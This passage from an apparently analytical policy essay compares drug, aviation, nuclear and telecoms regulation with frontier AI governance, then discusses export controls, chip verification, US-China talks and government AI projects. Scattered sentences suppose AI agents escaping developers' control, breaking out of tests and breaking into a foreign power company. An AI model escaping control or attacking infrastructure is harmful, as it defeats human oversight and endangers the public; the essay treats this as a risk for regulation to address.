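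*Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell and colleagues, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

Regulation explains part of the decline. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had less demanding rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. If the two countries were otherwise alike, other causes explain a threefold fall in America, and its stricter rules explain the further halving.

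Scannell and colleagues also blame the drug industry's past success. A new drug for high blood pressure has to improve on cheap, effective existing pills, so each advance makes the next one harder. They suspect that companies also overspent on research and relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target in the body. The steady fall since 1950 fits these gradual causes better than one law passed in 1962, although the FDA has also added requirements over time.

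The decline stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel and colleagues, attributes this to better genetic evidence about which targets to pursue and more work on rare diseases. The FDA also became more willing to accept smaller trials for serious illnesses. A strict regulator can therefore allow faster progress when companies have better evidence and the rules leave room for judgement.

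### The Bell System's monopoly and its patents

In 1956 the Bell System owned or controlled 98 per cent of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of local ones. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90 per cent of telephone equipment. Regulators limited Bell's prices and profits but let it keep its monopoly. Its research arm, Bell Labs, employed about 1 per cent of the country's scientists and engineers, and invented the transistor, the solar cell and much else.

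The government sued in 1949 to split Western Electric from the rest of Bell. The Defense Department lobbied to keep Bell whole because it considered the company vital to national security. Under the 1956 settlement, Bell stayed intact but had to license its 7,820 existing patents without charge and keep out of other industries.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of free licensing by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, compared with similar patents that Bell did not own. Over five years, free licensing raised citations by 17 per cent, or about 1,000. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies.

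There was no such gain in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could use Bell's inventions but had nobody to sell to. The gains came in industries where Bell did not compete. Citations are an imperfect measure of useful innovation, but Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study.

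The government broke up Bell in 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), by Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, found that American telecommunications patents then rose by about a fifth, mostly because of companies unconnected with Bell. Bell Labs had produced important ideas, but the monopoly slowed others who might have developed them. For instance, Bell Labs engineers proposed the cellular telephone network in 1947, but Americans could not buy the service until 1983, though slow decisions about radio frequencies also contributed to the delay.

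A law that made AI developers share old models or patents would probably have similar effects. It would help companies in other fields, but not a rival developer whose customers could buy only through Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

### The four industries compared

| Industry | Firms that remained | Who could check and punish | Safety | Pace of innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Dozens of operators, later fewer and larger | NRC, with INPO and insurers | Large improvement after 1979 | Existing plants ran better, but almost nobody built new ones |
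| Large passenger aircraft | Two | FAA and foreign regulators, with much checking by the makers | Fatal accident rate down about 200-fold since 1959 | Steady but slow; fuel efficiency up about 1% a year |
| Prescription drugs | A few dozen large firms and many small ones | FDA before sale, courts afterwards | Most unsafe drugs stopped; some harms found years later | Fewer drugs per research dollar until about 2010 |
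| Bell System | One | Price regulators and antitrust courts | Not a major issue | Outstanding research, slow entry by others |

Passenger aircraft come closest to a constrained equilibrium. The market is highly concentrated, regulators can stop a product, and safety has improved for decades. But a new version of an airliner takes about five years to develop and certify, while four AI models broke the capability record within a few months in early 2026. No industry in the table has combined few firms, strict safety rules and progress that fast.

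### What AI regulators can borrow

Approving every AI model the way the FDA approves drugs would take far too long. The FAA's method is more suitable because the agency approves a company's procedures and then supervises how the company applies them. But developers update models constantly, and the worst failure on the Boeing 737 MAX came from treating a new function as a small change to an old system. An AI regulator would need to be told about any update that made a model more capable or more independent, even if the model's name stayed the same.

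Regulators could ground all of the nearly 400 MAX aircraft then in service because each one was large, registered and visible, but nobody can withdraw every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that comparing AI with nuclear technology encourages people to overestimate how well governments can control AI's spread. Checks on the most dangerous open models therefore have to come before release, as they do for drugs.

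The older industries also learned from accidents they could survive. After an air crash, investigators can find the cause and airlines can fix the rest of the fleet. An AI system that escaped its developer's control, or helped someone start a pandemic, might leave no chance to do this.

AI regulators also lack the data that makes air travel's safety record so convincing. Airlines operate nearly 40 million flights a year, enough to measure even a very small risk. Suppose five frontier developers went ten years without a catastrophe. That would be only 50 developer-years of experience, and if each developer had a constant chance *p* of causing a catastrophe each year, the probability of seeing none would be

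(1 − p)⁵⁰

The chance of a clean record is still 5 per cent when *p*, the annual risk for each developer, is about 6 per cent. A clean decade therefore could not rule out a risk of nearly 6 per cent a year for each developer with 95 per cent confidence. The risk would also change with every generation of models, so even this estimate overstates what a clean record could show.

Near misses are the best substitute. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Pilots who do so usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. AI developers could report escaped agents and failed safeguards to a similar neutral body, including the many cases that California's law doesn't cover.

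An AI version of INPO would be weaker than the original because AI developers compete for the same customers. An accident at one developer brings scrutiny of all of them, but Anthropic might still gain business after a minor accident at OpenAI, whereas a nuclear operator could not take over another utility's territory. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on lessons from aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies can still use developers' expertise to deal with new risks. Developers could share information about attacks and near misses this way, but they are unlikely to punish one another unless insurers or a regulator give them a reason. Bill Reilly, who helped lead the inquiry into the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, took the same view of oil companies and wanted any industry body to supplement strong federal regulation.

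The lesson about delegation applies most directly to AI, because developers already run most of the tests on their own models. Unlike the FAA's representatives at Boeing, METR's researchers at Anthropic have an outside employer, which is an advantage. A law could go further and require anyone who tests a model for the regulator to report serious concerns directly to the regulator, even when the developer has broken no rule. The regulator could also rerun a random sample of the developer's tests and compare the results, much as the FAA did on alternating weeks. If the results differed, it would need the power to suspend the model, since the grounding of the MAX cost Boeing more than a thousand times as much as its earlier fine.

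## Could foreign rivals or governments upset the arrangement?

An American law on frontier AI cannot bind Moonshot or DeepSeek in China, whereas a country can keep an unsafe aircraft out of its own airspace. American developers could therefore lose their lead if a long delay applied only to them. Governments could also upset the arrangement by changing the rules suddenly, making private deals with companies or taking over frontier training themselves.

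### What one country's rules can still achieve

Foreign competition weakens some safety rules much more than others. Better containment at OpenAI would stop its agents from breaking out of a test, whatever developers in China do. Rules on containment, security and internal testing therefore reduce accidents even if only one country adopts them.

Rules against misuse are less effective. A criminal who cannot get hacking help from Claude can wait roughly four to seven months, by most estimates, for an open-weight model with similar skills. The rules still help if software companies use those months to fix their vulnerabilities.

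Since 2023, China has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the government. But those rules deal mainly with political content and public order, so they are unlikely to delay a model because it is good at hacking.

### How much delay the leaders can afford

If safety rules delayed the American leaders by three months, and the best developer outside the rules were four months behind, the leaders would keep a one-month lead. At the recent rate, one month of progress adds about 1.2 points on Epoch's index, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Whether foreign rivals could upset the arrangement depends heavily on which estimate of the lag is right.

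| Best rival's lag | Six-week delay | Three-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1.5 months ahead | Level | 3 months behind |
| 4 months (low end of AISI's range) | 2.5 months ahead | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind |
| 7 months (high end of AISI's range) | 5.5 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| 9 months (forecast in Tom's Hardware) | 7.5 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead |

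The table assumes a one-time delay. If a rule holds back each finished model for three months while the developer keeps working on the next, the lead shrinks by three months and then stops shrinking. If a rule stops research for three months every year, a four-month lead disappears during the second year.

The table also assumes that the rival keeps its usual pace, although followers learn from the leaders' models. Let *L* be the lag, *d* the delay and *f* the share of the delay that passes on to the follower because it has nothing new to copy. The remaining lead is

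L − (1 − f) × d

If half the delay passes on, a three-month delay leaves 2.5 months of a four-month lead instead of one.

Chip supply affects the lag itself. A follower with less computing power can wait for training to become cheaper. If its computing falls from C₀ to C₁ and training costs fall by a factor of *k* each year, the extra wait in months is

12 × ln(C₀/C₁) / ln k

If costs fall threefold a year, a follower that loses 24 per cent of its computing power falls another three months behind, enough to offset the leaders' delay. If costs fall sixfold a year, it would have to lose 36 per cent to fall equally far behind. These figures probably overstate the effect of chip controls, because a follower can move chips from serving customers to training, or rely more on distillation.

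### Chip controls and the ways around them

In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. If each chip performed as well as those in the earlier training example, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in about three days.

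None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported advanced chips and sold computing time to customers in China. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets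 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A training run at California's threshold would take more than ten years on 750 chips. The limit also counts linked data centres together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a company cannot avoid it by splitting one run across many small sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule may have little effect on Chinese training before February 2027.

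The rule could also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to say export law didn't cover renting out computing power, and asked Congress for authority to restrict it. The department now claims that a 2023 rule already banned the practice.

Congress may settle the matter. In early December, leaders of both chambers agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law.

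| How China can get computing power | Current US restriction | What the bills would add |
|---|---|---|
| Buy American chips | Licence required; nothing better than the H200 | AI Overwatch Act: no chips of the newer Blackwell class for at least 18 months |
| Rent chips abroad | Licence required above about 750 chips | AI Overwatch Act: measures against remote access |
| Smuggle chips | Blacklists of suspected companies | Chip Security Act: location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips |
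| Make its own chips | Limits on sales of chip-making machines | Match Act: tighter limits, negotiated with allies first, and permission needed to service restricted machines |

Chip smuggling is a problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, The Business Times reports. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use software that can show auditors where its chips are.

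### Do controls buy time or create a stronger rival?

Amodei argues that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead and give developers room to work more carefully, according to Infocom. Trump instead concludes that strict safety rules would let China catch up. Amodei's argument is consistent with the figures above, because a given delay does less harm when China is further behind.

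Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, a protected home market in which to grow and improve. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but protected markets have helped other industries develop. But the shortage of advanced chips has also hampered Chinese AI developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on these chips was a bigger problem for his company than a lack of money.

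The low demand for H200s counts against Huang's argument. China kept building its own chips when it could have bought better American ones, so lifting the controls now probably wouldn't stop it. But the original controls may have convinced China that it needed its own supply. Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are "probably many years behind", though as a senior official he has reason to say that the policy is working.

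Whether export controls help the United States largely depends on when AI becomes most dangerous. Suppose controls keep Chinese developers four months further behind until 2030, but lead China to make competitive chips in 2032 instead of 2035. That trade makes sense if you expect recursive self-improvement before 2030, but if you expect it in the mid-2030s, the controls may leave the United States with less influence when it matters most.

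A longer lead over China also helps safety only if the companies spend the extra time on safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI were level in November, so they would still put pressure on each other. Without a rule that binds both, they could spend the extra months racing each other.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a channel could, for example, keep China from assuming a deliberate attack if an American company's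 agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company.

After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never take major military action without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes that promise. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. Nothing they have announced limits how fast either country develops AI.

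### Checking an agreement on pace

An agreement to slow down would need inspectors who could find large groups of chips and tell what they were being used for. Belfield describes several tools he designed for a group of countries led by the United States. Each advanced chip would have a unique number in a register, and inspectors would check a random sample.

Inspectors can catch a large violation by checking a small sample. Suppose a country registers a million chips and secretly moves 29,000 of them, enough for the 100-day run in the earlier example. An inspector who asks to see 100 random chips from the register has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

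Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the sender. If a chip were moved from Europe to China, its reply would arrive tens of milliseconds later, which is much easier to detect than the few microseconds Belfield suggests.

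It is hard for inspectors to learn what a chip is doing without seeing a company's secrets. Under one proposal that Belfield cites, they would send demanding calculations to random chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run would fail to answer in time. Inspectors would still need another way to tell whether a developer was using a finished model to speed up its research, since serving customers and automating research can look similar from outside.

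None of these methods detects chips missing from the register. If China made most of its own chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as data centres. This is another drawback of export controls if they speed up Chinese chip production.

The computing limit would also have to fall each year, as better methods reduced the computing a given model needs. China might see such an agreement as a way to lock in the American lead, so it would probably ask for something in return, such as better access to chips.

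### Can Europe's rules spread through trade?

Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) say Britain lacks the EU's "market-shaping power".

The effect should be strong for model testing. A developer usually trains one main model for the whole world, so a dangerous ability it discovers while preparing the model for Europe is also present in the version it sells in America. Better security for the model's parameters also protects everyone.

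Developers can easily release a model on different dates in different countries. Suppose a developer has $67 billion of annual revenue, Anthropic's recent rate, with a 50 per cent gross margin and a fifth of its sales in Europe. The margin and the European share are invented. If customers spent nothing during a three-month delay, the developer would lose $8.4 billion of gross profit from a worldwide delay and $1.7 billion from a delay only in Europe. Leaving Europe altogether would cost it $6.7 billion a year. The developer would accept tests costing tens of millions of dollars to stay in Europe, but it would not delay a model worldwide for three months, because that would cost more than a year without European sales.

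Companies have already withheld AI products from Europe. In 2024, Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU. The EU has even less influence over a Chinese developer that earns little in Europe. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against DeepSeek's app in January 2025, people could still download the company's open-weight models elsewhere. The EU can therefore make companies that want European customers run tests and complete paperwork, but it probably cannot set the pace of AI development worldwide.

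### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government cited national security but did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

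The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart say that informal negotiations ended the order and that the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The suspension lasted 18 days, almost as long as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the August figures.

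The episode showed that the US government can stop a frontier model within hours, even though no federal safety law gives it that power. But export law was poorly suited to the job, because an American can misuse a hacking model as easily as a foreigner can, and an order based on nationality affects a British safety researcher as much as a Chinese spy. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

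### Why private deals make the rules unstable

In *Presidential Regulation*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) describe how presidents regulate the economy with their own powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies. Courts review the use of these powers less strictly than ordinary regulation. They conclude that regulating this way is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary administrative law. Meyer and Sitaraman expect presidents to do it more, because courts are examining regulatory agencies' work more closely.

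The suspension of Anthropic's models fits this description. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, so other developers could not learn how to keep their own models available. The decision to allow H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue also fits, because it turned a security restriction into something the government could trade.

Unpredictable enforcement also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a government order would cost a developer $10 billion, and better safeguards cost $1 billion. If orders depend on safety, the safeguards might cut the chance of an order from 20 to 5 per cent, saving $1.5 billion on average, so the developer would buy them. If orders depend mostly on politics, the safeguards might cut the chance only to 15 per cent, saving $500 million on average. That is less than they cost, so the developer would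 do better to spend the money on lobbying.

The one real advantage of presidential power is that it can deal quickly with an urgent danger that Congress did not foresee. A law could preserve that speed by letting an agency suspend a model immediately for a short period, such as 14 days. The agency would then have to publish its reasons and persuade a court to continue the suspension. Officials could keep sensitive evidence secret but still tell other developers what kind of danger led to the order.

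Congress is trying to reduce the president's discretion over chip exports. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for chip sales to countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales, The Business Times reports. No federal law yet gives Congress a similar power over orders that suspend AI models.

### A government project to build frontier AI

A government that didn't trust private developers could take over frontier training. Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would share the cost of huge data centres. The proposal is based partly on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The partnership would begin with a pilot and, if that succeeded, grow, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce chips would give companies and allies a reason to join.

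Belfield expects this to be safer than private competition because the members would no longer race one another. In the race model described earlier, they could use their whole lead over China for precautions. Several governments would also share control, for example through chips that start a training run only after every partner has approved it with a cryptographic key.

Requiring every partner government to approve a training run would block more dangerous runs, but also more safe ones. Suppose five governments each have a 50 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run, and they judge independently. All five would approve it only 3 per cent of the time. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe run, all five would approve a safe run only 59 per cent of the time. In practice, the protection against dangerous runs would be weaker, because the governments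 would probably rely on the same evidence and could make the same mistake.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second for security, behind a national project, because more people would have access, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he says experts disagree.

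One argument in his 2024 paper has since weakened. He thought data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars might be too expensive for all but the richest companies, but Anthropic alone has now committed at least $441 billion. Companies can evidently raise the money, so governments would have to justify a takeover mainly on grounds of safety and democratic control.

A single project would also lose the variety of ideas and the basis for comparison that several developers provide. China could respond with a larger effort of its own. In the race model, that response would undo some of the safety gain if governments feared losing the race more than companies do.

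The greatest danger is that whoever controlled the project could use it against political opponents or the public. A lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that AI could greatly concentrate presidential power under existing legal doctrine, even without superintelligence. A president who controlled the only frontier models could use them for surveillance or propaganda while denying them to courts, legislators and journalists. For this reason, Belfield ranks a purely national project last on resistance to misuse.

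Allies could reduce this danger if they held some of the keys and hosted some of the data centres. They have good reason to ask for both, since the June order cut off their citizens along with everyone else's. But an American president, especially one who opposes "globalist regulation", is unlikely to give foreign governments a veto over the country's best AI. A joint centre for testing models would be easier to start with, because allied inspectors could gain experience and trust without any government giving up control of its own developers.
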